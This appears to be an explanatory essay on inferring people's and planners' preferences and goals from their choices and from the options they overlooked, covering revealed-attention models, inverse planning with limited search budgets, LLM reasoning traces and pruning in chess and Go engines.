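An observer who knows what a shop has in stock and what a shopper buys, but not which products she considers, can still work out some of her preferences. When the muesli sold out, she switched from oats to granola, so she had considered the muesli and prefers oats to it. When the oats sold out too, she switched from granola to rye flakes, so she prefers granola to oats, and therefore to muesli. Yet when the shop has only granola and muesli, she buys the muesli, so she must have ignored the granola.

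A more obvious method, proposed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, gives the wrong answer here. It treats one option as better for someone than another if, when both are available, they sometimes choose the first and never the second. This customer never buys granola when muesli is in stock, so by that rule muesli is better for her.

However, the removal test can't show that she overlooks her favourite cereal, rye flakes. When all four cereals are in stock, she buys oats, although the rye flakes are in the second aisle. Whenever she does buy rye flakes, removing another cereal never makes her switch, so the observer can't establish that she prefers them to anything.

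The test can also detect someone who searches harder when a decision is difficult. Suppose a traveller can go by train, coach or shared car. He likes the shared car best, but it is hard to find. If he sees both a train and a coach, he can't easily decide between them, so he looks further, finds the shared car and takes it. If he sees only one of them, he takes it without looking further. He therefore takes the shared car when all three are available, but not when either the train or the coach is removed. From this, an observer can conclude that he prefers the shared car to both and overlooked it whenever he had just one alternative. An observer who saw only his choices between the shared car and one alternative might think he likes the shared car least.

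### When the removal test fails

If removing options that someone didn't choose never changes their choice, the removal test doesn't reveal which options they considered. They may have considered every option and picked the best, or considered only the one they picked. This seriously limits the test's usefulness for studying consistent planners. For example, if a travel assistant recommends the same airline's flight whatever else is on sale, the test can't show whether it compared that flight with the others.

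Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest two ways to learn more. One is to assume that people always consider at least two options, so that every choice between two options shows which one the person prefers. These preferences can help show what the person ignored on longer menus. The other is to collect evidence about attention directly, for example by tracking eye movements or the web pages people visit.

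Observers can also record how a choice changes while someone is still thinking. If a person first selects y and later replaces it with x, they knew about both and preferred x. Dean used this method in an experiment with Andrew Caplin and Daniel Martin. Participants chose from lists of sums written out in words, such as "four plus eight minus four", and earned the value of the sum they chose. In an ordinary version of the task that did not record changes, they failed to choose the best of ten short sums 7% of the time. With forty long sums, they failed 65% of the time and lost an average of $7.12. An observer who assumed that participants had compared all forty would have to conclude that they often preferred less money, though some of the failures may have been arithmetic mistakes.

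The assumption about attention may also be false. A shopper at a crowded shelf buys apricot jam without noticing the fig or plum jam. When the shop stops selling fig jam, the shelf becomes easier to take in, so she notices the plum jam, likes it better than the apricot, and buys it instead. An observer using the removal test would wrongly conclude that she had considered the fig jam and preferred apricot to it.

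*When more is less* (Lleras, Masatlioglu and colleagues) instead assumes that a shopper who notices a product on a crowded shelf will also notice it on an emptier one. This assumption suits crowded shelves better. The shopper bought the apricot jam when the shelf was crowded, so she must also have noticed it later on the emptier shelf, when she bought the plum. She therefore prefers plum to apricot. Under this assumption, the same two purchases reveal nothing about the fig jam. *Attention Overload* (Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar assumption about probabilities, that each option is less likely to be noticed as the menu grows.

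People also don't look at the same options every time, so Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2017) let the consideration set vary at random in *A Random Attention Model*. They assume that removing an option never makes any particular combination of the remaining options less likely to be the consideration set. If removing b then makes someone choose a less often, they must sometimes have considered both and preferred a.

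In one example, an online shopper likes product c best, then a, then b. She uses two search engines and several devices, and a smaller screen shows her fewer results. She buys product a 50% of the time when all three products are available, but only 15% of the time when b is gone, because c then moves up into view. An observer can correctly infer that she prefers a to b, but can't tell where c ranks. Her choices also fit logit attention, a more specific theory in which every possible consideration set has a fixed weight. An observer who adopted that theory would wrongly conclude that she likes c least.

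Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2023) ran a large online experiment to compare several accounts of how people choose. They could reject the standard account, in which people consider every option and their tastes vary, but not logit attention. Yet the search example shows that a theory can fit the choices perfectly and still get the preferences wrong.

### Why behaviour can't separate goals from planning flaws

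The methods in this section all assume that people choose, or at least tend to choose, the best of the options they consider. Without that assumption, any goal can fit any behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann prove. Let R be a goal and p a planning method, including any biases. Together they explain a behaviour π if p(R) = π. For any goal R, we can choose a p that produces π whatever the goal is, so p(R) = π and R fits the behaviour.

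This remains true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. An observer who picks one of the goals that fit the person's behavior and acts on it could therefore do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that whatever someone does on another person's behalf, some possible goal makes it at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

A planning method that ignores its goal is a strange explanation, and a preference for simpler explanations might seem to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure, several absurd explanations of the peanut shopper do very well:

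- She has no goals and simply carries out a fixed set of responses.
- Her only goal is to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she always succeeds.
- Her only goal is to avoid doing exactly what she does, and she always fails.

Any full explanation of her behaviour is enough to predict what she will do. A few more lines of code can then turn that prediction into any of these absurd explanations. So none of them can be much longer than the shortest full explanation, at least in a reasonable programming language.

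The same notation shows why a goal and its opposite are about equally simple explanations of the same choices. Let −p be a method that treats every goal as its reverse, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The choices of a shopper who likes bargains can therefore also be explained as those of a shopper who hates bargains and usually chooses badly, and this second explanation is longer only by a couple of minus signs.

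Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person is much more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every human bias and its strength. One objection is that people's behaviour may be complicated because it comes from real goals and biases. In that case, the sensible explanation might also be the shortest, and a preference for simplicity wouldn't count against it. Even if this objection is right, it doesn't help distinguish the shopper from her double.

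The removal test can show which options someone considered, but to learn what she wants, the observer also has to assume that she is trying to choose well. Suppose the customer in the supermarket always buys the cereal she likes least among those she considers. The observer's conclusions about what she considered and ignored would still be correct, because they depend only on her choosing consistently, but every conclusion about her preferences would be backwards.

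*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) calls such assumptions normative, meaning that they concern what someone values or what counts as a mistake, and can't come from observation alone. Armstrong's examples include that people are at least weakly rational and that they often don't think of courses of action they have never seen before. An observer who accepts the second assumption will be slower to conclude that a missing option was rejected.

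Armstrong is unsure how many such assumptions an observer would need. In the optimistic scenario, a few examples of preferences and biases would let a learning system make sense of everything people have written about psychology and work out the rest from there. In the pessimistic scenario, the brain uses much of the same machinery for preferences and biases, so a few examples wouldn't separate them. A reader commenting on the essay suggested also recording what people approve of. Someone might approve of saving money but keep spending it. If the same preference lies behind the approval and the spending, the mismatch shows that one of them is biased, but the observer still has to decide which.

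An observer could also assume that people get better with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer watching someone who is still learning how to get what they want. They consider learners whose average shortfall shrinks towards zero, and learners who gradually become Boltzmann-rational. They prove that the observer can infer the goal with guaranteed accuracy in some of these cases, and that no such guarantee is possible in others.

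Looking inside the planner provides evidence that behaviour can't, but this evidence also needs interpreting. A second essay, *Learning human preferences*, distinguishes knowing a system's internal structure from knowing what its parts mean. An observer might have a complete diagram of the system and still not know which part holds its beliefs and which its preferences. To label them, the observer needs further assumptions, some of which can be modest. For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, so a part that changes with every new observation is more likely to hold beliefs.

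## How does Bayesian inverse planning handle a search that stopped early?

Someone who takes a long route home may have seen the short one and chosen badly, or may have stopped looking at the map before finding it. The Boltzmann rule describes only the first mistake, because it assumes that people know what every option is worth but sometimes choose a worse one. An observer needs a model of the search, including when it stops, to allow for the second.

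*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduces Sequential Inverse Plan Search, which infers a planner's goals even if its search stopped early. The method simulates planners that have different goals and limited search budgets, and keeps the goals whose simulated planners behave like the real one.

The main example is a maze with three gems, some locked doors and some single-use keys. An agent that wants the blue gem picks up one key, ignores two others, and uses its key on the first door in its way. It needed the two keys it ignored, and now it can't reach any gem. No competent planner who wanted the blue gem would do this, so an observer who assumes competence will look for some other goal.

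### Simulating a planner that gives up

The observer starts with a prior probability for each possible goal. The experiments used between three and twenty goals, all equally likely at the start.

Each simulated planner then draws a random search budget, the number of states it may examine before it has to act. The budget follows a negative binomial distribution, as if each state had a 5% chance of producing a stop signal and the search ended at the second signal. With these settings, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used in most of their tests, the average budget is 2 × 0.95/0.05 = 38 states. Budgets vary widely, with about 10% of searches ending before the tenth state and about 4% reaching 100 or more.

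The planner spends its budget on a noisy version of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet expanded, where expanding a state means working out what each possible action would lead to from there. For each state s on the list and a goal g, it adds the cost of getting there, c(s), to an estimate of the cost still to come, h(s, g):

f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g)

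Ordinary A* always expands the state with the lowest total. The noisy version picks state s with probability

P(expand s) = exp(−f(s, g)/γ) / Σ exp(−f(s′, g)/γ)

where the sum runs over the candidate states and γ sets how random the search is. If costs are in steps and γ is 1, a state whose total is one step longer is a bit more than a third as likely to come next. At the value of 0.1 that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly used, it is about 22,000 times less likely, so their planners rarely stray from whatever looks most promising.

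The goal affects this formula only through the estimate h. In the blue-gem example, h is the distance to the gem through the maze, ignoring doors. Ignoring doors is a general shortcut that works for any gem, but it gives different distances for each one. The search order can therefore depend on the goal even when the shortcut is general, which complicates the argument that general shortcuts make skipped plans uninformative.

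When the budget runs out, the planner follows the path to the state it selected most recently. It draws a new budget and plans again only when it reaches the end of that path or ends up in an unexpected state. The agent in the maze gets stuck this way. If you ignore doors, a spot just behind the first door looks very close to the blue gem, so a short search may well end there. A longer search could have revealed that the agent would need more keys.

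### Working back from the moves to the goal

In principle, the observer should add up the probability of the agent's moves over every budget and every plan, separately for each goal. There are far too many to do this exactly, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a particle filter, which is a collection of weighted guesses. Each guess consists of a goal and a simulated plan for reaching it. After every move the agent makes, the observer:

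1. extends any simulated plan that has run out, by running another limited search;
2. multiplies the weight of each guess by how well its plan matches what the agent just did;
3. if a few guesses now hold most of the weight, replaces the poor ones with copies of the good ones.

The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by guesses with that goal. For difficult cases like the failed plan, the observer sometimes tries switching a guess to a goal near the agent's current position, or redoing the guess's plan from about where it went wrong. This lets the observer recover a goal it has dropped.

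In the blue-gem example, when the agent takes the first key, the observer is unsure which of the three gems the agent wants. The observer drops the red gem as a candidate when the agent walks past the door leading to it. It settles on the blue gem when the agent turns towards that gem's first door, shortly before the agent uses up its key, and keeps that inference afterwards.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the main method that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared with theirs, adds Boltzmann noise to the choices of an ideal planner. It rated the red gem the most likely goal even after the agent was stuck, and then stopped updating because no route to any gem remained. Another method, which penalises plans for being longer than the best possible one, ended up rating all three gems equally likely, although it had already ruled out the red one. Only the method that allowed for short searches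 could explain why an agent that wanted the blue gem ignored the keys it needed.

The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when the agent was three-quarters of the way through. The number in brackets is how many states the method examined. The last column is for a version of the baseline that was given in advance the states the agents would visit, which is information no real observer could have.

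| Task | Possible goals | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Inverse reinforcement learning | The same, with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger | 3 | 67% (1,429) | 92% (10,000) | 86% (2,500) |
| Gem mazes | 3 | 74% (2,099) | 33% (250,000) | 80% (10,000) |
| Stacking blocks to spell words | 5 | 91% (2,506) | 56% (250,000) | 96% (10,000) |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% (13,321) | 5% (250,000) | 100% (10,000) |

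The ordinary baseline did no better than guessing in the mazes and the server attacks because it has to work out the value of actions for every goal in advance, and these tasks were too large for it to finish. When given advance knowledge, it beat Sequential Inverse Plan Search in all four tasks by this measure, though it usually gave the true goal a lower probability. The table is therefore good evidence that simulating short searches saves computation, but weaker evidence that short searches are a better theory of why planners make mistakes.

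The failed plans and a comparison with human observers are better evidence for that. In a pilot study, eight people watched ten routes through the mazes, six of which were inefficient or failed, and judged which gem the agent wanted. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of Sequential Inverse Plan Search and at 0.51 with those of the baseline, even when the baseline had advance knowledge.

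Goals were harder to infer from planners that stopped searching sooner. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cut the planners' average search budget from 38 states to 8 without adjusting the observer model to match, accuracy fell from 73% to 53% in the mazes and from 87% to 70% in the word task. This is partly because planners that search so briefly behave quite randomly.

### What an unexpanded branch is worth

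The observer in these experiments sees where the agent goes but not which states it examined before moving, so the observer has no record of the branches the agent never expanded. The calculation below extends the published method to an observer who can watch the search.

Suppose a planner has either goal 1 or goal 2, and one branch of its search tree looks much more promising under goal 2. In this invented example, each expansion picks that branch with probability 0.1 under goal 1 and 0.5 under goal 2. The probability that the planner never picks the branch in n expansions is 0.9ⁿ under goal 1 and 0.5ⁿ under goal 2. The likelihood ratio in favour of goal 1 is therefore (0.9/0.5)ⁿ, or 1.8ⁿ.

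| Search budget | Chance of absence under goal 1 | Chance of absence under goal 2 | Likelihood ratio for goal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expansion | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Five expansions | 59% | 3% | 19 |
| One or five, equally likely | 75% | 27% | 2.8 |

An observer who doesn't know the budget has to average the probabilities before dividing, and the result is much closer to 1.8 than to 19. A five-step search would almost certainly have picked the branch under goal 2, so nearly all the absences under that goal come from one-step searches. The absence is also evidence about the budget. If the two goals were equally likely initially, it raises the probability that the planner stopped after one expansion from 50% to 69%.

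This calculation assumes the probabilities stay constant and the expansions are independent. With 38 expansions, the same formula would favour goal 1 by about five billion to one, which is implausible. In a real search, the probability of picking a branch changes as other states join the list. One misleading estimate can also keep a branch at the bottom of the list throughout the search, in which case five absences provide little more evidence than one.

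An observer with a full record of the search could do better by using the noisy A* formula to calculate the branch's probability at each expansion, pₜ(g). The likelihood ratio would then be the product, over all the expansions, of

(1 − pₜ(goal 1)) / (1 − pₜ(goal 2)).

If the branch looks equally promising under both goals, every factor is 1 and its absence doesn't help distinguish the goals. A full record also shows which states the planner expanded, so the observer can multiply the probabilities of those picks instead. A branch that looks very promising under one goal makes every other pick less likely under that goal, so this product already accounts for the missing branch, and counting its absence again would exaggerate the evidence.

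The table also assumes that the goal doesn't affect when the search ends. Many planners stop as soon as they find something good enough, so they tend to search less when the goal is easy. For such a planner, a short search is evidence about the goal.

### Inferring the goal and the budget together

An observer would like to infer the planner's search budget too, as Jacob, Gupta and Andreas do in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023). They imagine an agent that chooses an orange star over a blue one. In a second maze, the best route to the orange star is just as long but harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star. A Boltzmann model can't explain the switch, because the value of each star is the same as before. A planner that prefers orange but can't look far enough ahead would make the same switch.

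The method gives each agent, or group of agents, a probability distribution over budgets. It then looks for the goals and distributions that together make the observed behaviour most likely. Many search methods can stop at any point and give an answer, so the observer doesn't have to run a separate search for every budget, which would be slow. One search of 20 steps also shows what the planner would have done after 1, 2 or 19.

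Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount. It correctly predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. It also inferred almost perfectly how far ahead the agents looked, and Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from misjudging the exits' values. Even though the agents were built to match the observer's model, knowing how far ahead they looked didn't fully reveal how they valued the exits.

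The second test used records of nearly 47,000 rounds of a game in which one person describes one of three colours so that another can pick it out. A speaker who thinks about the listener might call a purple square "blue" if another square is an even clearer purple. The budget here is the number of steps of such reasoning. With players grouped by skill, the method identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the Boltzmann version. With games grouped by difficulty, it did slightly worse, at 82.7% against 83.5%. The inferred budgets still made sense, since the weakest players seemed to describe colours literally, while stronger players sometimes reasoned about the listener.

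In chess, the method predicted 44.17% of people's moves when it grouped players by rating. A rival method that varied how much players relied on search rather than first instincts predicted 43.77%. Inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. However, Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player was trying to win and separately learned how to value positions, so the results show that an observer can estimate a budget when the goal is already known.

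In the star example, an observer can tell goals from budgets because the agent faces both an easy search and a hard one. An observer who can choose the situations could arrange this deliberately. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) takes this approach, choosing environments whose results should provide the most information about the limits on someone's planning.

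Searching longer won't help a planner that has left something important out of its model of the situation. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* models drivers who first choose which objects to keep in mind, weighing each one's usefulness against the effort of attending to it, and then plan perfectly with only those objects in mind. A driver who ignores ice sees no reason to go around an icy patch, however long they plan.

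The researchers simulated 1,000 such drivers and tried to infer their biases from 125 drives each. They identified a bias towards ignoring traffic cones more accurately than a bias towards ignoring parked cars. Hitting a cone does little harm, but hitting a parked car ends the trip, so even drivers biased towards ignoring parked cars have a strong reason to notice them, and the bias affects their driving less. As a result, more dangerous blind spots can be harder to infer from behaviour.

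### Reading a search from a written trace

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which might give an observer the record of the search that the maze experiments lacked. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to use this reasoning in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They had 27 models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board, where players can put a piece on any empty square. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, they used another language model to turn 9,696 traces into search trees containing only the moves the player had explicitly named.

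They then fitted weights for how much each model valued features of the board, such as three pieces in a row, and compared several accounts of how the model used its search. In one account, the model chose among the moves it had named by following each line of play to the end. In another, it judged each named move only by the position immediately after it. The short-sighted account predicted moves better for every model analysed. It alone was right on 1,236 turns, while the other alone was right on 512.

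An experiment on three of the models supported this. When Chen and colleagues deleted the concluding paragraphs and all the reasoning about the chosen move, the models changed their move between 32% and 60% of the time. When only the text about the move and its immediate consequences was put back, they changed it between 2.5% and 4.5% of the time. Restoring the deeper lines of play made almost no further difference.

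An observer should be careful about what counts as the budget. If a model names three opening moves and then writes out twenty positions that might follow, it probably had three chances to think of a missing opening move, not twenty-three. Using the larger number in the branch calculation would make the absence look far more significant than it is. A move may also have influenced the model without appearing in the trace.

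Knowing which moves a model had named still helped predict its choice, especially for models that named only a few. This suggests that those models make much of their decision when they propose moves. But all the models had the same goal of winning, so the experiment didn't test whether a trace could reveal an unknown goal. The fitted weights showed differences in how the models judged positions, such as how seriously they took the opponent's threats.

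Computer scientists have also used goal recognition to guide planning. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) treats each unfinished path in a planner's search as the observed behaviour of another agent, and estimates how likely that agent is to be heading for the goal. The planner then extends the paths that seem most likely to be heading there. If this works, unfinished paths must contain some information about where they are going, but the estimate depends on which complete paths the observer knows about, and the observer may know only a sample of them.

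### Options a learner stops trying

An observer who can't see someone's search can sometimes still watch them try options and give up on them. Suppose a friend is playing several slot machines and working out which pays best. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, show that an observer can learn about the machines from the friend's choices, without seeing any winnings. This works because someone who is still exploring sometimes plays machines other than their favourite.

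They also prove a limit on how accurate the observer can be. If the friend plays a machine N times on average, the observer's expected error about its payout is at least

(1/16) × min(1/√N, 1).

The friend has to play the machine four times as often to halve this minimum error. But good learners quickly abandon poor machines, typically playing each one only about log T times in T rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles that number, which lowers the minimum error by about 30%. An observer therefore learns less about the other machines when the friend is better at finding the best one.

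Abdel Sadek and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about learners whose average shortfall shrinks towards zero. If such a learner picks the same option every time, the other options may be worthless or exactly as good, and an observer can't tell which, however long they watch. In general, the observer can find out only what the learner likes best.

They get a better result for learners who gradually become Boltzmann-rational, because such learners keep choosing worse options at a rate that reflects their value. Apart from a constant, the observer can estimate an option's value as

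(1/β) × log(share of the time the learner chose it).

If the learner has never chosen an option, its share is zero and the formula gives it a value of minus infinity. The guarantee that Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove therefore applies only after the learner has tried every option at least once.

Options that the learner rarely tries also cause problems. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to recover the learner's beliefs about the value of each option, which may be wrong, rather than the true values. They show how to calculate the believed difference in value between two options from the probabilities of choosing them, for a family of learners that choose at random according to their beliefs.

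Small errors in those probabilities matter much more when the learner rarely picks the option. Suppose the learner follows a version of the rule based on the normal distribution, and the observer's estimate of a probability is 0.09 percentage points too low. This hardly matters for an option the learner picks 30% of the time, but for one it picks 0.1% of the time, it shifts the inferred value by about 0.6 of the learner's own standard deviation for that option. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the learner was reasonably likely to choose either option. An observer can conclude that a learner thinks poorly of an option it has almost abandoned, but can't reliably estimate how poorly.

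### Goals the observer never considered

Observers also have limited search budgets. The maze experiments gave the observer a short list of possible goals, but someone watching a stranger has to think of the possible goals as well as judge them. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied how people do this by showing 100 participants animations of someone stacking lettered blocks to spell a word and asking them to guess the word along the way. The available letters could spell between 145 and 807 English words, depending on the scenario.

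In this model, the observer first thinks of a few words that would complete the letters stacked so far, then uses inverse planning to discard those that don't fit the person's actions. For example, if someone puts "i" on top of "n" and "k", the observer might think of "pink". If the person then puts "t" on top of the "p" block, "pink" becomes unlikely, because they would have to take the "t" off again to spell it. An observer who only completed words would still guess "pink".

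The version that tracked only two guesses matched people best. On a scale where 1 means identical guesses, its overlap with people was 0.35, compared with 0.31 for an observer that considered every possible word and 0.30 for one that completed words without checking the actions. These differences are modest, and two groups of people overlapped with each other by only 0.44. Like people, the two-guess version also tended to stick with its early guesses when the opening moves suggested the wrong word.

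An observer who hasn't thought of the true goal will give its probability to whichever of the other goals fits best. In the branch calculation, five expansions favoured goal 1 over goal 2 by 19 to 1. But suppose the planner would never look at the branch under a third goal. The branch's absence is then certain under goal 3, so goal 3 fits the absence 1.7 times as well as goal 1 does. An observer who had only considered the first two goals would be confident of goal 1 and couldn't tell from the calculation that they had missed a better one.

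An observer can widen the search by building goals out of parts instead of listing them. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) represents candidate explanations of a demonstration as small programs that can combine goals, orderings and constraints. The observer still can't check every plan that might satisfy a program, so it samples some.

Another approach is to rule out hypotheses in groups. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) does this for an observer that has to work out which agents are on the same team and what each team's goal is. Two drones flying towards neighbouring buildings, for instance, might be surveying the area together or pursuing separate goals. The paper's test had 7,154,784 combinations of teams and goals. The observer calculates the best score that any combination in a group could reach, and skips the group if that score can't beat the best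 ones found so far. At the last step it built only ten complete combinations, yet it ranked the same one first as an observer that checked them all.

Those skipped hypotheses are pruned options in the strict sense, because the observer can prove that none of them would have had the best score. The proof requires that each team's score not depend on the other teams' goals, and it covers only the goals on the list.

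## What do the unexplored moves of a game engine show?

Game engines are a useful test of inferences from unexplored options because we already know that programmers build them to win. If an observer studies the moves an engine skipped and concludes that it has a different objective, the method has failed. Many engines also output how much of their search went to each move, so the observer can find out why the method failed.

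Saying that an engine aims to win is sometimes a slight simplification. KataGo is the strongest open-source engine for Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, KataGo also tries, as a secondary aim, to finish with a good score. Similar engines without this aim play very badly once they are far behind, because every move looks almost certain to lose and they have no basis for choosing between them. Someone who saw only those moves might think the engine was trying to lose.

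### Cuts that come with a guarantee

Chess engines have long used alpha-beta pruning, which skips positions that can't affect the engine's decision. Suppose an engine can play move A or move B, and its opponent has two possible replies to each. The engine scores the four resulting positions, and higher scores are better for the engine.

| Engine's move | Score after the first reply | Score after the second reply |
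|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 9 (never examined) |

The engine looks at A first. Its opponent would choose the reply that leaves the engine with 3, so A is worth 3. The engine then looks at the first reply to B, which leaves it with 2. B is therefore worth at most 2, so the engine will play A whatever the last position is worth, and it stops without looking at that position.

This cut proves that B is worth at most 2, but it doesn't limit the value of the skipped position, which is the best one in the tree. Perhaps the engine would win its opponent's queen there. An observer who treated the position as rejected would conclude that the engine places little value on winning queens, but the engine skipped it only because a sensible opponent would never allow it.

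Whether the engine skips anything also depends on the order of its search. If it had looked at B before A, it would have examined all four positions and still played A.

A* gives a different guarantee. The noisy version used to infer goals in the maze experiments picks states partly at random, but ordinary A* always expands the state with the lowest total of cost so far, c(s), and estimated cost to come, h(s, g). When it accepts a route of cost C, every state s still waiting on its list must therefore satisfy

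c(s) + h(s, g) ≥ C.

If the estimates are never too high, no route through those states could have been cheaper.

An observer can sometimes use this inequality to rule out a goal. Suppose a planner chooses a ten-minute walk to a bakery. Its list still contains a side street four minutes away, which it never expanded, and another bakery is three minutes down that street. If the goal were to reach any bakery, the estimate from the side street would be at most three minutes, for a total of seven, and A* would have expanded it before accepting a ten-minute route. So if the closer bakery was on the planner's map, its goal must have been the particular bakery it chose.

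Some Go programs can also skip moves because those moves are irrelevant. In a life-and-death problem, one player tries to save a group of stones and the other tries to capture it. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) examines programs that search for a complete proof of the answer and can ignore moves too far away to affect the group. The ignored moves might be excellent in an ordinary game.

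### Cuts based on a guess

Most of the shortcuts in a modern chess engine have no such guarantee. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) describes two used by Stockfish, a leading engine. In futility pruning, the engine abandons a position that looks much worse than something the player can already be sure of getting. In late move reductions, it searches moves near the end of its list less deeply, on the assumption that it has sorted the list well. A reported depth of 30 therefore doesn't mean that Stockfish has examined every line for 30 half-moves (turns by one player). It would correct any mistakes if it had unlimited time, but in practice its time is always limited.

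Maharaj and colleagues tested Stockfish 14 on a chess problem called Plaskett's puzzle. It baffled several grandmasters at a tournament in 1987 before the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White seems to be losing but can win by starting with a knight check and giving up the knight two moves later.

After 77 seconds, at a reported depth of 30, the winning first move wasn't among Stockfish's top five, and the engine rated White nearly three pawns behind. After 18 minutes, at depth 39, it had found the move and rated White four pawns ahead. In a corrected version of the puzzle, White can force checkmate within 30 half-moves, but Stockfish didn't find the mate until it reached depth 37, which took 24 minutes.

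Maharaj and colleagues think late move reductions probably caused the delay. Other moves leave White with more material, so Stockfish probably put the knight sacrifice near the end of its list and searched it less deeply. The order of the list reflects a rule of thumb about how to win, which is usually right because giving up a knight usually loses. An observer who saw the 77-second search might have mistaken this rule for an objective that ranked keeping the knight above winning.

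### How long a move can go unvisited

Engines modelled on AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, narrow their search differently. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) sorts Go programs into three generations. Those with hand-written rules reached medium amateur level, those that sampled many possible continuations reached strong amateur level, and those that combined sampling with neural networks became superhuman.

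The network does two jobs. It gives each legal move a prior probability, which is an estimate, before any searching, that the move deserves attention. It also gives each position a value, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The engine then runs many simulations, each of which follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a new one. At every step, as Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, explain, it follows the move a with the highest score on a formula known as PUCT:

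Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

- Q(a) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through the move so far.
- P(a) is the move's prior probability.
- N is the number of times the search has visited the current position, and n(a) is the number of times it has tried this move from there.
- c is a constant that sets how much the engine explores.

Everything after the plus sign is a bonus for exploring. A move's bonus shrinks each time the engine tries it and slowly grows while the engine tries other moves. Outside training, the engine normally plays the move it has tried most often.

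Suppose there are only two moves, c is 1.5, and the engine assumes that a move it hasn't visited is worth 0.1 less than its favourite. If the unvisited move has a prior of 0.01, the favourite has a prior of 0.99. The engine first tries the unvisited move when

1.5 × 0.01 × √N − 0.1 > 1.5 × 0.99 × √N / (1 + N),

which happens after about 190 simulations. If the prior is 0.001, it happens after about 6,300. The table gives the approximate number of simulations before the first visit for other assumptions too.

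| Prior of the unvisited move | Assumed as good as the favourite | Assumed 0.1 worse | Assumed 0.2 worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 190 | 350 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 6,300 | 19,700 |

Engines differ in the value they assume for an unvisited move. In the version that Trudeau and Bowling describe, that value is 0, halfway between winning and losing. The middle column therefore fits an engine that is slightly ahead, with a favourite worth 0.1. If the engine is slightly behind and its favourite is worth −0.1, an unvisited move looks better than the favourite, and a move with a prior of 0.01 gets its first visit after only about 50 simulations. The constant also affects these numbers. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, gives it as 1.1, which would raise the 190 to about 240.

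Still, the prior usually makes the biggest difference. The engine hasn't evaluated the position after an unvisited move, so such an evaluation can't be why it skipped the move. If a move with a prior of 0.001 is missing from a search of 5,000 simulations, the middle column can explain its absence, and the observer has no reason to suspect another goal. If it is still missing after 50,000, the formula no longer explains it, and the observer should look for another cause, such as a rule that removes the move.

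The prior comes from training, in which the engine plays against itself and the network learns to predict how the search divides its visits among the moves. A low prior therefore means that earlier versions of the engine seldom spent much time on such moves in similar-looking positions. Past success also influenced which months came to mind in the experiments on people, but those participants had a new task. The engine's goal has always been to win, so it is usually right to neglect a move.

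The prior is least reliable in positions that rarely come up in training. Trudeau and Bowling point out that AlphaZero explores mainly by adding random noise to the priors at the start of each search and by picking moves partly at random early in a game. As a result, it encounters less variety in later positions.

An online collection of KataGo's analysis for a small 9-by-9 board gives an idea of how often neglected moves are good. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports on an edition about 70% larger than the previous one. The extra search made KataGo's low evaluations of a great many moves more certain. Some moves that had looked only slightly worse than the best ones turned out to be much worse, while at least one that had looked clearly inferior might be good enough for a draw. The author knew of no leading line that the extra search had overturned. So an observer can be fairly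 confident that a typical neglected move is bad, but much less confident about any particular one.

### A winning move that Leela did search

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, also failed to solve Plaskett's puzzle, although it examined 60 million positions. Maharaj and colleagues found that 92.5% of those positions followed a knight capture and only 7.4% followed the winning check. The network had given the capture a prior probability of 15.8% and the check 7.4%.

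The capture's prior was about twice the check's, but Leela searched the capture more than twelve times as much. So the check's low prior can explain only part of the neglect, and the rest came from the values Leela found as it searched. White's sacrifice looks terrible until the engine has searched all the way to checkmate, so the lines it examined after the check seemed to lose, and it went back to the capture.

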